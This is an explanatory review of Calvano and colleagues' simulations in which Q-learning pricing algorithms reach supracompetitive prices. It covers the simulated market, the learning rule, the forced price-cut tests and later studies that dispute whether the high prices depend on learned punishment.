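# Calvano et al.'s simulations of pricing algorithms that learn to collude

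## The question, the simulated market and the learning algorithm

Pricing algorithms are computer programs that set a seller's prices with little or no human input. Hotels and airlines have used simple versions for decades, with rules that people wrote in advance. Newer programs can learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. If several sellers in a market use such programs, the programs might learn to keep prices high together, even though nobody programmed them to.

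The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, most of them then at the University of Bologna, used simulations to test whether pricing algorithms can learn to collude. They published the results in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (*American Economic Review*, October 2020). They let two learning programs set prices against each other in an artificial market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and exchanged no messages, yet prices ended well above the competitive level. The economists concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel dispute this interpretation in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tests it further.

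The result drew attention because competition law mostly targets agreements. US courts read Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, as a ban on agreements between competitors, and they usually want evidence of some overt communication. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, the economist Harrington (2019) argued that firms do not violate it if their programs arrive at high prices independently, reacting only to ordinary market data. Automated pricing was already common by then. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015.

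### When high prices count as collusion

A supracompetitive price is higher than the price sellers would charge if each maximised its own profit in a single round. Such prices can arise without collusion, as in Harrington's example of a government that sets a minimum price above the competitive level. Harrington defines firms as colluding when their strategies contain a reward-punishment scheme. Under such a scheme, a seller that keeps its price high can expect its rivals to do the same, but one that undercuts them can expect a response that lowers its later profits. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens without any agreement or communication.

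Calvano and colleagues adopt the definition because it separates high prices that are likely to last from those that are not. Buyers pay too much in both cases. But if a program charges a high price only because it has not learned that a lower one would earn more, its owner is likely to replace it. If undercutting really would lose money, given how the rival reacts, the owner has no reason to change anything.

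A market with only two prices is enough to show how deterrence works. Den Boer and colleagues took the market of the 2020 paper and allowed only the competitive (Nash) price, about 1.47, and the monopoly price, about 1.92. When both sellers charge the competitive price, neither gains by changing its own price in a one-round market. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. One seller's profit per period depends on both prices as follows.

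| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

In a single round, a seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. Both sellers therefore charge it and earn 0.2229 each, although each would earn 0.3375 if both charged the high price.

Suppose that the sellers meet every period, and that each charges the high price if both charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. A seller that undercuts earns 0.3679 in that period, 0.0304 more than if it had kept to the high price. In the next period both charge the low price, and the undercutter earns 0.2229, which is 0.1146 less than it would have earned otherwise. After that both return to the high price. The discount factor δ is the weight that a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Undercutting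 is unprofitable if 0.1146 × δ is larger than 0.0304, which is true when δ exceeds about 0.265. In the 2020 simulations δ is 0.95, so the discounted loss is about 0.109, more than three times the gain. The punishment is also credible, because a seller that kept to the high price while its rival charged the low one would earn only 0.1180 in that period.

Undercutting is more profitable when more prices are available, because a firm can choose a smaller price cut. If its rival charges the monopoly price, a firm earns the most, roughly 0.41, by charging about 1.66. One period of competitive pricing then deters undercutting only if δ is above about 0.65. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.40 if the punishment lasts forever. A δ of 0.95 is well above both thresholds.

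Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, pointed out that sellers that do not remember past prices cannot punish anyone, so competition in every period is the only equilibrium. Yet in Waltman and Kaymak (2008), *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, simulated sellers without memory produced less than the competitive quantity. These sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and producing less has the effect of charging more. Waltman's 2011 thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, reprints the figures. Two sellers would jointly produce 24 units in the competitive equilibrium and 18 under full collusion. Without memory, and with a learning rate of 0.5, they produced 20.8 on average after settling.

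Waltman and Kaymak called this collusive behaviour, meaning any joint profit above the competitive level. For a simplified case with two sellers and two output levels, they also showed how it arises. Occasionally both sellers try low output in the same period and find it profitable. Under the learning method, sellers experiment less when one option looks much better than the other. Low output looks much better once they have found it, so they seldom leave it, even without punishment for doing so.

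Calvano and colleagues thought the reduced output looked more like a failure to learn the best strategy than like collusion. They add that output fell even further among short-sighted sellers without memory than among far-sighted sellers with memory, which is true of the runs with four or five sellers. With two sellers, the far-sighted ones with memory cut output further, to 19.6. The objection still holds, because a seller that nobody can punish gives up profit whenever it restricts output. Prices or quantities alone cannot distinguish collusion from a failure to learn, so the 2020 experiment was designed to let the researchers inspect the learned strategies themselves.

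### The market

The baseline market has two sellers, each with one product that costs 1 per unit to supply. Both set their prices at the same moment, period after period. The products are close substitutes without being identical, and buyers may also buy nothing. Demand for seller *i*'s product is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a_1 - p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a_2 - p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Each option's exponential term is its score, and demand for a product is its score divided by the sum of all three scores. A product's score rises with its quality *a* (2 for both sellers) and falls with its price *p*. The last term is the score of buying nothing, which equals 1 because Calvano et al. set *a*₀ to 0. The parameter μ, here 0.25, measures how different buyers consider the products to be. When μ is smaller, a slight price difference makes more buyers switch.

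Economists call this logit demand and use it widely in empirical work. It is also still a standard setting for research on pricing algorithms. For example, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses the same kind of market to compare Q-learning with other methods, including large language models.

If both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.47, the formula gives each about 47 percent of potential buyers, and 6 percent buy nothing. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.92, each gets about 36 percent, and 27 percent buy nothing. If one seller then cuts its price to 1.47 while the other stays at 1.92, it gets roughly 78 percent and the other gets 13 percent. Each seller's profit is its share multiplied by its margin over cost.

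The learning method needs a finite list of prices. Calvano and colleagues allow fifteen, equally spaced from about 1.43, slightly below the competitive price, to 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price. Neither the competitive nor the monopoly price is on the list, which matters when reading the results. Each seller remembers only the two prices charged in the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and, with fifteen prices to choose from in each, 3,375 pairs of situation and price. Assuming that a seller can see its rival's last price is mild for online trade, since Amazon lets sellers look up current and past prices automatically. In the baseline, demand never fluctuates and no seller enters or leaves.

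### The learning rule

Both sellers use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. It estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Calvano and colleagues chose it because it is popular among computer scientists and has few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning. It also shares its basic architecture with the more elaborate programs that reached a superhuman level at Go and chess.

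The estimates sit in a Q-table with one cell for each of the 3,375 pairs. A cell holds the algorithm's current estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing the best-looking price ever after. When the algorithm has charged price *a* in situation *s*, earned profit π and arrived in the new situation *s′*, it revises that one cell:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

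The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest experience. The main experiment uses α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. For example, a cell might stand at 5.600 when both sellers charge the monopoly price and each earns a profit of 0.3375. If the best value in the next situation is also 5.600, the experience is worth 0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.600 = 5.6575, and the cell moves to 0.85 × 5.600 + 0.15 × 5.6575, or about 5.609.

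A rival's punishment can affect the table through the last term of the rule. Suppose that the seller had undercut instead and earned 0.3679, but that the rival's likely reaction had already lowered the best value in the next situation to 5.500. The same calculation gives about 5.599, so the cell for undercutting goes down slightly despite the higher profit. The algorithm only records that certain prices tend to lead to less profitable situations, and it has no concept of a rival, a threat or an agreement.

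The example also shows why learning is slow. Earning 0.3375 in every period for ever is worth 0.3375 / 0.05 = 6.75, and one visit moved the cell less than one hundredth of the way from 5.600 to that figure. Calvano and colleagues note that in a steady state the newest profit has a weight of only α(1 − δ), which is 0.0075 here. Even if the sellers charged the monopoly price in every period, the cell would need about 92 visits to close half of the gap. The algorithm updates only one of its 3,375 cells each period.

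The rival's learning adds a further difficulty. Mathematicians have proved that, under suitable conditions, a single Q-learner finds the best strategy in an environment that does not change. There is no such guarantee for two Q-learners, because each one's environment includes the other's changing behaviour. The authors could therefore check only after each run whether the algorithms had settled down and whether the strategies they settled on were any good.

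### Exploration, stopping and the measure of profit

An algorithm that always charged the price with the highest current estimate would never find out that its other estimates were wrong. It therefore has to explore by sometimes choosing a price at random. The probability of a random choice in period *t* is e^(−βt), which starts at one and falls towards zero. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so an algorithm still picks its price at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2 percent of the time after a million. Exploration alone brings it to each cell about 20 times on average. More exploration is not always better, because one seller's random prices make it harder for the other to learn. Calvano et al. ran the baseline with 10,000 combinations of α and β to see how much the results depended on these values.

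Each cell in the table starts at the discounted profit from charging its price for ever against a rival that picks among the fifteen prices at random. Each price therefore has the same starting value in all 225 situations. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is about 1.58, so an algorithm that never learned anything would charge about 1.58 whatever had happened before. This is above the competitive price, but it involves no reaction to the rival, so any such reaction in a finished strategy must have come from learning.

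A session is one complete run, in which the same two algorithms play each other until their strategies stop changing. Calvano et al. treat the strategies as settled when neither algorithm's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. They stop any session that reaches a billion periods, though nearly all settled after between about 400,000 and several million. Because chance strongly affects a single session, they ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and report averages.

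Their main measure is the profit gain, written Δ:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller after learning, πᴺ is the competitive profit of 0.2229, and πᴹ is the monopoly profit of 0.3375. A Δ of 0 means competitive profits and a Δ of 1 means monopoly profits, which are 51 percent higher. Small values of Δ need careful interpretation because the competitive price is not on the list of available prices. If both sellers charged the nearest available price above it, Δ would be about 0.12.

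Some later studies apply the same scale to prices, which gives a collusion index. This index is not interchangeable with Δ, because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. If two sellers both charge the price halfway between the two, about 1.70, their collusion index is 0.5 and their Δ is about 0.71.

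## What the simulated sellers learned

Once their strategies had settled, as they did in nearly all sessions, the sellers earned far more than competitive profits. Across the 10,000 combinations of α and β that Calvano and colleagues tried, the average Δ lay between 70 and 90 percent, and in the main experiment it was about 85 percent. Two sellers would earn that much if both charged about 1.77, roughly two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

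Both sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28 percent of the main sessions. In another 37 percent, each seller kept to its own constant price, and in the rest, prices cycled, usually over two periods. A two-period cycle may only mean that the sellers were heading for a price between two on the list. Cycles of three or more periods, which occurred in 12 percent of sessions, look more like failed coordination, and Δ was lower in those sessions, at 79 percent.

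To see whether the sellers could have earned more, Calvano et al. calculated the most profitable reply to each finished strategy. In about half of the main sessions, both sellers were already playing a best response on the path of play, that is, in the situations that came up. In the other half, the mistakes were small. Averaged over all sessions, a seller gave up 0.2 percent of its discounted profit, often because the ideal price fell between two listed prices and the seller picked the worse one. The sessions with mutual best responses had almost the same Δ as the whole set (85.4 against 84.9 percent), so the high profits do not depend on sellers overlooking better strategies.

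Sellers met the stricter test in very few sessions. It requires a best response in all 225 situations, including those that never arise once prices have settled. Punishments would occur in these situations, so a seller may be right not to undercut, given how its rival would react, even though that reaction is not the rival's most profitable one. The average loss from not playing a best response was still below 2 percent over all situations.

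### Sellers that could not profit from colluding

Calvano et al. repeated the experiment under two conditions in which collusion should not occur. When the sellers had no memory, and so could not punish a price cut, the profit gain Δ was only slightly above what the price list itself produces. Making the sellers more short-sighted, by lowering the discount factor δ from 0.95, also reduced Δ. At δ = 0.35 it was 16 percent, and up to 12 of those points could come from the price list alone.

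Calvano et al. think these results rule out a failure to learn as the explanation for the high prices. If clumsy learning were enough to keep prices high, it should also have kept them high among sellers that could not punish or did not care about later profits. But those sellers, for whom competitive pricing was the only equilibrium, priced almost competitively. Waltman and Kaymak's sellers without memory, by contrast, had restricted their output.

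The two controls are more convincing together than either is alone. A seller without memory has only 15 cells to learn instead of 3,375, so its success is little evidence of how well sellers fill in the larger table. Short-sighted sellers have the full table, but changing δ also changes how fast their estimates move. When δ fell below 0.35, Δ rose again slightly, contrary to theory. Calvano et al. attribute the rise to faster updating, which can disrupt learning while the rival is still exploring. Learning errors can therefore raise prices in this market, though the effect was small in these runs.

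### The forced price-cut test

To find out what stops a seller from undercutting, Calvano and colleagues made one algorithm cut its price for a single period after a session had finished. The other algorithm followed its learned strategy throughout, and the one that had cut its price returned to its own strategy in the next period. They repeated this for every possible price cut and recorded how both sellers responded.

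The most common shared price was 1.78, reached in almost a fifth of the sessions in which both sellers settled on the same price. However much one seller cut its price, the rival responded in the next period by lowering its own by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The seller that had made the cut then charged slightly more than the rival, on average between 1.55 and 1.58. Prices then recovered, in most cases within five to seven periods.

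A cut to 1.58 is close to the most profitable one for a single period. By the demand formula, it raises the seller's profit from 0.322 to about 0.353, a gain of 0.031. In the next period, with both prices near 1.55, the seller earns about 0.25, which is 0.07 less than without the cut. That loss is more than twice the gain, and profit stays reduced for several more periods. Altogether, the cut lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent. With δ at 0.95, a steady stream of profit is worth twenty times one period's profit, so the loss is 60 to 80 percent of one period's profit.

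The results were similar from other starting prices. When the algorithm made the price cut that was most profitable in the short run, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable overall in more than 95 percent of cases. Calvano et al. interpret this response as punishment, although den Boer and colleagues showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price path.

The price wars were mild and temporary. Prices stayed well above the competitive level even at their lowest point, and no session ended in the permanent price war that many theoretical models use as the threat against undercutting. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the exploration phase, when sellers trying random prices sooner or later undercut each other by accident. If their strategies answered every cut with a permanent price war, both sellers would be trapped at low prices. They also found that the settings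 of α and β that produced sharper responses to a price cut tended to produce higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

### Variations on the market

The authors then changed the market one feature at a time, keeping α and β as in the main experiment.

| Change to the baseline | Average Δ, percent |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Three sellers | 64 |
| Four sellers | 56 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76 |
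| Demand varies at random, smaller swings | 80 |
| Demand varies at random, larger swings | 70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60 |
| Products are perfect substitutes | above 77 |
| 100 prices to choose from instead of 15 | 70 |
| Price list extended down to just below cost | above 60 |

In theory, more sellers make collusion harder. In these simulations they also make learning harder, because the table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. When Calvano et al. gave three sellers more exploration to partly offset this, Δ rose to nearly 75 percent. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four, though some later experiments found more of it in the larger groups.

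Unequal costs reduced joint profit less than the usual view of cartels would suggest, and they did not seem to make coordination harder. The sellers settled on prices that gave the less efficient seller a disproportionate share of the gain, whereas maximising joint profit would have required it to sell less.

Collusion weakened most when a seller could enter and leave the market. In these runs, a seller joined the market and left it after 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. Fewer than 10 percent of sessions ended with the sellers' strategies being best responses to each other. Reactions to price cuts were weak, and undercutting was profitable in a sizable fraction of cases. Profits were still far above competitive levels, but much of that excess is not collusion by the paper's definition, because nothing deterred a seller from undercutting to earn more.

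Each run changed only one feature, so the table cannot show how several complications would combine. The authors also list conditions they had not tried, including lasting shocks to a single firm's costs. With such shocks, a seller could not tell whether its rival had stopped colluding or now had lower costs. They wonder, too, whether different kinds of algorithm would find it harder to coordinate.

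### How long it takes, and whether it pays

With the middle values of α and β, sessions took 850,000 periods on average to settle. That is 97 years if prices change every hour, and still about eight years if they change every five minutes.

Much of the delay comes from exploration. Punishment cannot work against a rival that mostly picks prices at random, because the rival's next price hardly depends on what anyone did. Den Boer and colleagues proved that when exploration is frequent enough, the only equilibrium is to charge the best price against a random rival, regardless of past prices. They calculated that in their two-price market, punishing a price cut for one period becomes an equilibrium only once the chance of a random choice falls below 29 percent. At the rate exploration fades in the 2020 paper's main experiment, this takes about 308,000 periods.

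Even then, both sellers have to happen upon the high price at the same time, and do so several times in quick enough succession that neither abandons it. Cutting exploration short does not help. When den Boer and colleagues made exploration fade ten times faster than in their own baseline, the share of sessions that ended in strategies with a reward-punishment scheme fell from 46 to 16 percent. When it faded a hundred times faster, the share was 1 percent.

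Calvano et al. also asked what the eventual profits are worth to a firm at the start. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a unit of profit in period 165 is worth about 0.0002 units at the start, and everything earned after that period contributes less than 0.1 percent of the total. The algorithms learn almost nothing in those first 165 periods, and on average they choose their prices at random in more than 164 of them.

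Random pricing is profitable in this market because most of the fifteen prices lie above the competitive one. Two sellers that pick from the list at random charge 1.70 on average and earn 0.280 each, halfway between the competitive and the monopoly profit. Den Boer and colleagues drew up another list, centred on the competitive price, on which random sellers earn 0.172 each, more than a fifth below the competitive profit. Any early gain or loss therefore comes from the choice of price list.

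The 165-period limit depends on a value of δ that few real firms would have. If prices change hourly, 165 periods is about a week, and firms care about profits beyond next week. Raising δ to 0.999975 would extend the limit to just over 400,000 periods. But Q-learning works badly when δ is very close to 1, and Δ fell substantially at such values when the list of possible prices was centred on the competitive price. The objection about calendar time does not depend on δ, since a firm would still have to accept decades of mostly random prices.

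A firm could also choose a different program. Den Boer and colleagues paired the Q-learner with Exp3, a standard rule that scores each price based on the profits it has brought and picks high-scoring prices more often. Exp3 ignores the rival's past prices. There is a proven limit on how far its earnings can fall below what the best single fixed price would have earned, whatever the rival does. The table gives the row seller's discounted profit from the first period onwards when δ is 0.9999, on the same scale as Δ.

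| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Seller uses Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A seller earns more with Exp3 whichever program its rival uses, but both sellers would earn more if both used Q-learning. Choosing an algorithm therefore has the same structure as choosing between a high and a low price in a single round. Exp3's advantage depends on a long horizon. At δ = 0.95, the two programs did equally well because neither had time to learn.

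The comparison covers about 84,500 periods, and at the end the Q-learner still picks its price at random about 70 percent of the time, so Exp3 is beating an algorithm that is still learning. This does not contradict Calvano and colleagues, who claimed only that a finished strategy leaves a clever opponent little to exploit and left open whether the same is true during learning. But the result does give firms a good reason not to train a Q-learner in a live market.

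These figures come from the 2022 working paper. *Management Science* published a later version online in June 2026 (Tinbergen Institute, *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition*, 2026). In it, den Boer and colleagues argue that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective, and that the first alternative rule they tried outperforms it. They add that the simulated competitors start at the same moment, with the same algorithm, settings and price list. They suggest that real firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise so closely.

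Calvano and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their algorithms learn slowly, and offered several answers. Profits begin to rise long before the strategies settle, even after allowing for the effect of random prices, though the early gains are modest. Firms could also train their algorithms in a simulated market before using them, as the developers of the Go program AlphaGo did. They conceded that this may help less with pricing, because different rivals may coordinate in different ways and the simulation may not match the market. Den Boer and colleagues object that a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them. Calvano and colleagues also pointed to financial markets, where millions of trades can happen within days, but said their model does not apply there as it stands.

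Their remaining answer was that better algorithms should learn faster. Q-learning treats the prices on its list as unrelated options, so a good result at 1.78 doesn't change its estimate for 1.74. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested this conjecture in the same market with soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to estimate the value of prices and to choose among them. Each observation changes the estimates for nearby prices as well, and the sellers can charge any price within the range. The method also learns where to explore, so it can experiment less in situations where it has already found what works.

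Some pairs reached high prices backed by punishment within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly pricing. But average Δ over 100 runs was only about 30 percent, lower than if two sellers had picked prices at random from the same range. Frick repeated the forced price-cut test and found that 36 percent of the cuts were unprofitable. That figure may not reflect learned punishment, because 41 percent of cuts were already unprofitable at 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. A seller gains little by undercutting a low price, whether or not its rival would respond. The profitable cuts typically raised discounted profit by only hundredths of a percent.

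Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another modern method. Sellers using it reached a Δ above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly pricing, but they did so by charging high prices whatever their rival did.

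## Whether the high prices depend on punishment

The forced price-cut test records prices, but different strategies can produce the same prices, so finding out whether punishment keeps prices high requires examining the strategies themselves. With fifteen prices, the number of possible pairs of strategies has 530 digits, which is too many pairs to list. Den Boer and colleagues therefore used their two-price version of the market, where they could check every pair.

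### The two-price market

In this market, each of the two sellers charged either the high or the low price last time, so a seller can face four situations. It can choose either price in each, which gives it 16 possible strategies. Den Boer and colleagues write a strategy as four letters, with C for the high price and D for the low one. The first letter is the seller's price after both sellers charged the high price, the second after only its rival charged the low price, the third after only the seller charged the low price, and the fourth after both charged the low price.

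Once exploration has ended, the baseline market has three equilibria, and both sellers use the same strategy in each. The first strategy is to always charge the low price (DDDD). The second is grim trigger (CDDD), which charges the high price only if both sellers did so last time, so a single price cut ends the high prices for good. The third is win-stay, lose-shift (CDDC), the strategy with the one-period punishment described earlier, in which a seller keeps its price after a good profit and switches after a poor one. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which compares Q-learning algorithms with people, the most successful algorithms also learned win-stay, lose-shift.

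Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. About 41 percent ended with both sellers playing win-stay, lose-shift, 2 percent with both playing grim trigger, and 4 percent with both always charging the low price. The other 53 percent did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, and pairs outside the two collusive equilibria must account for at least 30 of those 75 percentage points. The shares may differ when sellers choose among fifteen prices. Den Boer and colleagues also used the stricter standard for equilibrium, a best response in every situation, which very few of the 2020 sessions met.

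They also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the price-cut test but is not an equilibrium. Seller A plays CCDC and seller B plays CDCC. Both start at the high price, and one has to cut its price in period 1.

| Period | If A cuts: price of A, price of B | If B cuts: price of A, price of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | high, high | high, high |
| 1 | low, high | high, low |
| 2 | low, low | high, high |
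| 3 | high, high | high, high |

If A cuts its price, B lowers its own, both sellers then return to the high price, and A loses money overall, which looks like punishment. But if B cuts its price, A does not respond. B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375, while A kept charging the high price and earned 0.1180.

Pairs as lopsided as this cannot have been common in the 2020 sessions. A test that cuts one seller's price would cut the unpunished seller's price about half the time, and Calvano and colleagues found that fewer than 5 percent of the most tempting cuts were profitable. So at most about one pair in ten could have been this lopsided. Still, the example proves that a pair can pass the test without being in equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues also asked for tests of lasting price increases and decreases.

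### How prices can stay high without punishment

The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes traced high prices to the way an algorithm updates its estimates. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) describes their experiment. Two sellers offered identical products, which cost 2 to supply, to buyers who would pay up to 10. Neither seller had any memory, so the only equilibrium was to price at cost. One version of the algorithm updated only its estimate for the price it had just charged, as the 2020 algorithms do, and prices settled well above cost. Another version also worked out what other prices would have earned and updated those estimates too, and prices soon fell to the competitive level. But this version needs information about the market that the 2020 algorithms did not have.

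Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* how two algorithms can keep cooperating because each learns only from its own choices. In their game, two players each have two dollars and either keep them or put them into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and split equally. If *g* is 1.8, each player ends with 3.60 dollars when both invest and 2 dollars when neither does. A player that keeps its money while the other invests ends with 3.80 dollars. Each player earns more by keeping its money, whatever the other does, yet Q-learners without memory invested most of the time when *g* was high.

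This happens because the two players' estimates become inaccurate at the same time. While both invest, each learns that investing pays well. Eventually one tries keeping its money, finds that this pays even better, and switches. The other soon switches too, and both earn little. Each player then updates its estimate for keeping the money almost every period, so that estimate falls quickly. It rarely tries investing, so its estimate for investing still reflects the time when both invested. Investing soon looks better again, and both return to it. Neither player is punishing the other, since neither remembers what the other did.

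Frequent exploration prevents these cycles because it keeps both estimates up to date. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, players that start with equal estimates always end up keeping their money if the chance of a random choice is above 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*). This threshold is 18 percent when *g* is 1.2 and 67 percent when *g* is 1.8.

In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that such results depend on how the algorithms explore. They call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains it, and spurious if the sellers fail to notice that undercutting would be profitable. They compared two ways of exploring in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who would pay up to 2. The first was the random exploration used in the 2020 paper. The second was optimistic initialisation, which Asker and his co-authors had used. Under this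 method, the algorithm starts with far too high an estimate of what each price will earn, so it lowers its estimate for each price it tries and moves on to another.

Without memory, sellers that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while optimistic sellers settled at much higher prices. With memory, optimistic sellers charged high prices even when δ was close to zero and no punishment could have mattered to them. Sellers that explored at random priced competitively when δ was low and earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit when it was high.

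These comparisons are good evidence that the 2020 prices do not come from optimistic initialisation. They are weaker evidence of punishment, because the reply tests for it with the same price-cut test that den Boer and colleagues had criticised. The reply also casts doubt on a robustness check in the 2020 paper, in which Calvano and colleagues started all estimates at a large constant value, switched random exploration off, and reported that the algorithms "learn to collude almost perfectly". Starting with such high estimates is a form of optimistic initialisation, so some of that collusion may have been spurious.

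Sellers with memory can also reach high prices without punishing each other. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved this for Q-learners that start with every estimate at zero. If all firms happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, they never learn that undercutting is profitable, and they keep charging that price afterwards. The proof shows that this has a positive probability but not that it is likely. The same argument works for the competitive price. Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which the final strategies do punish, as grim trigger does.

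### Responses to price rises

Epivent and Lambin (2024) found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that price rises set off price wars, as price cuts do. If the low prices after a cut are punishment, one might expect a seller that raises its price to escape them. Their algorithms also sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalised departures from those outcomes.

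In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Kauê Lopes de Moraes and Rodrigo De Losso of the University of São Paulo repeated the test on a large scale. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the 2020 market, then froze the strategies by switching off learning and exploration. When they forced one algorithm to cut its price, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices. This answers den Boer and colleagues' concern that many sessions in the 2020 paper might not have followed the average pattern. When they forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival lowered its own price in 960 pairs, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51.

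This does not by itself rule out collusion. Calvano and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 reply that grim trigger also responds to any departure from the agreed price, though they found it puzzling that algorithms should learn to punish price rises. Harrington's definition depends on whether a seller that undercuts can expect lower profits later, which can be true even if its rival would have reacted to a price rise in the same way.

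Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the return to high prices is no evidence of why prices fell. With two frozen strategies and 225 possible situations, prices must eventually settle into a repeating pattern, whatever the strategies are. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 situations led to the same pattern, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same result in 2020, when sellers returned to their long-run prices from every starting point in 92 percent of sessions. They took this as a sign that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested tables filled with random numbers, which returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, in about 14 periods. Trained pairs did so in 99 percent of trials, in about 5 periods.

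The strongest evidence for punishment in the 2020 paper comes from small price cuts. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one is forced to cut to 1.74. In the next period the rival charges about 1.54 and the seller that made the cut charges about 1.55, both far below the forced cut, before prices recover. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would produce this further drop, but not a system simply drifting back to its resting point.

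Overshooting rules out a smooth drift back to 1.78, but it is compatible with strategies that set a low price in almost every unfamiliar situation, whatever led to it. Exploration could produce such strategies. In the main 2020 experiment, an algorithm visited each cell about 20 times through random choices alone, mostly while its rival was also choosing at random. The best price against a random rival is about 1.58, close to what sellers charge after a cut. The low prices may therefore be partly left over from exploration, though they would still make a one-period cut unprofitable.

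Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a similar explanation. As exploration fades, the sellers visit only a few situations around their settled prices, and the rest of the table stays almost untrained. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso predicted that a longer price list, and so a larger table, would weaken coordination. As predicted, the average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

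The result for the longest lists may arise simply because the algorithms barely learned. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is what an algorithm would charge if its table started as in the 2020 simulations and it then learned nothing. With 100 prices the table has a million cells, so two million periods allow about two visits to each. With 200 prices it has eight million cells. Nearly all pairs also ended at the same price on these lists, as one would expect with so little learning. In the 2020 simulations, where sellers trained until their strategies were stable, Δ was still 70 percent with 100 prices.

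### New partners

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues rematched trained algorithms to test whether they had learned a general rule for rewarding high prices and punishing cuts that would work with a new partner. The algorithms kept learning but no longer explored. Δ fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then rose almost to its earlier level as the algorithms adjusted to each other. They settled in less than a tenth of the original training time. The researchers concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific".

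Rematching algorithms with their strategies frozen shows how they price against a new rival before they can adjust. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, did this with a list of 20 prices. Collusion broke down, and sellers priced competitively on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the original 15 prices. Across 2,000 random matchings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. If both sellers charged about 1.53, the price that corresponds to an index of 0.134, their Δ would be roughly 22 percent, so the initial collapse was very similar in the two rematching experiments.

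Sellers that punish could also produce that collapse if each had learned to defend a different price. But the index was just as low, at 0.138, when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price. From most starting points, these sellers did not return to a price that both had learned.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found one way to make collusion survive a change of partner. When each seller could remember only its own last price, high prices carried over to new partners in some of the markets they tried. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, also found learned schemes that ignore the rival's actions. He calls this self-punishment, because the seller's own strategy makes it lose money after it cuts its price. Such a scheme does not deter a firm that can change its program, because a rival that cannot see a price cut cannot respond to it. A program that kept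 undercutting would therefore earn more.

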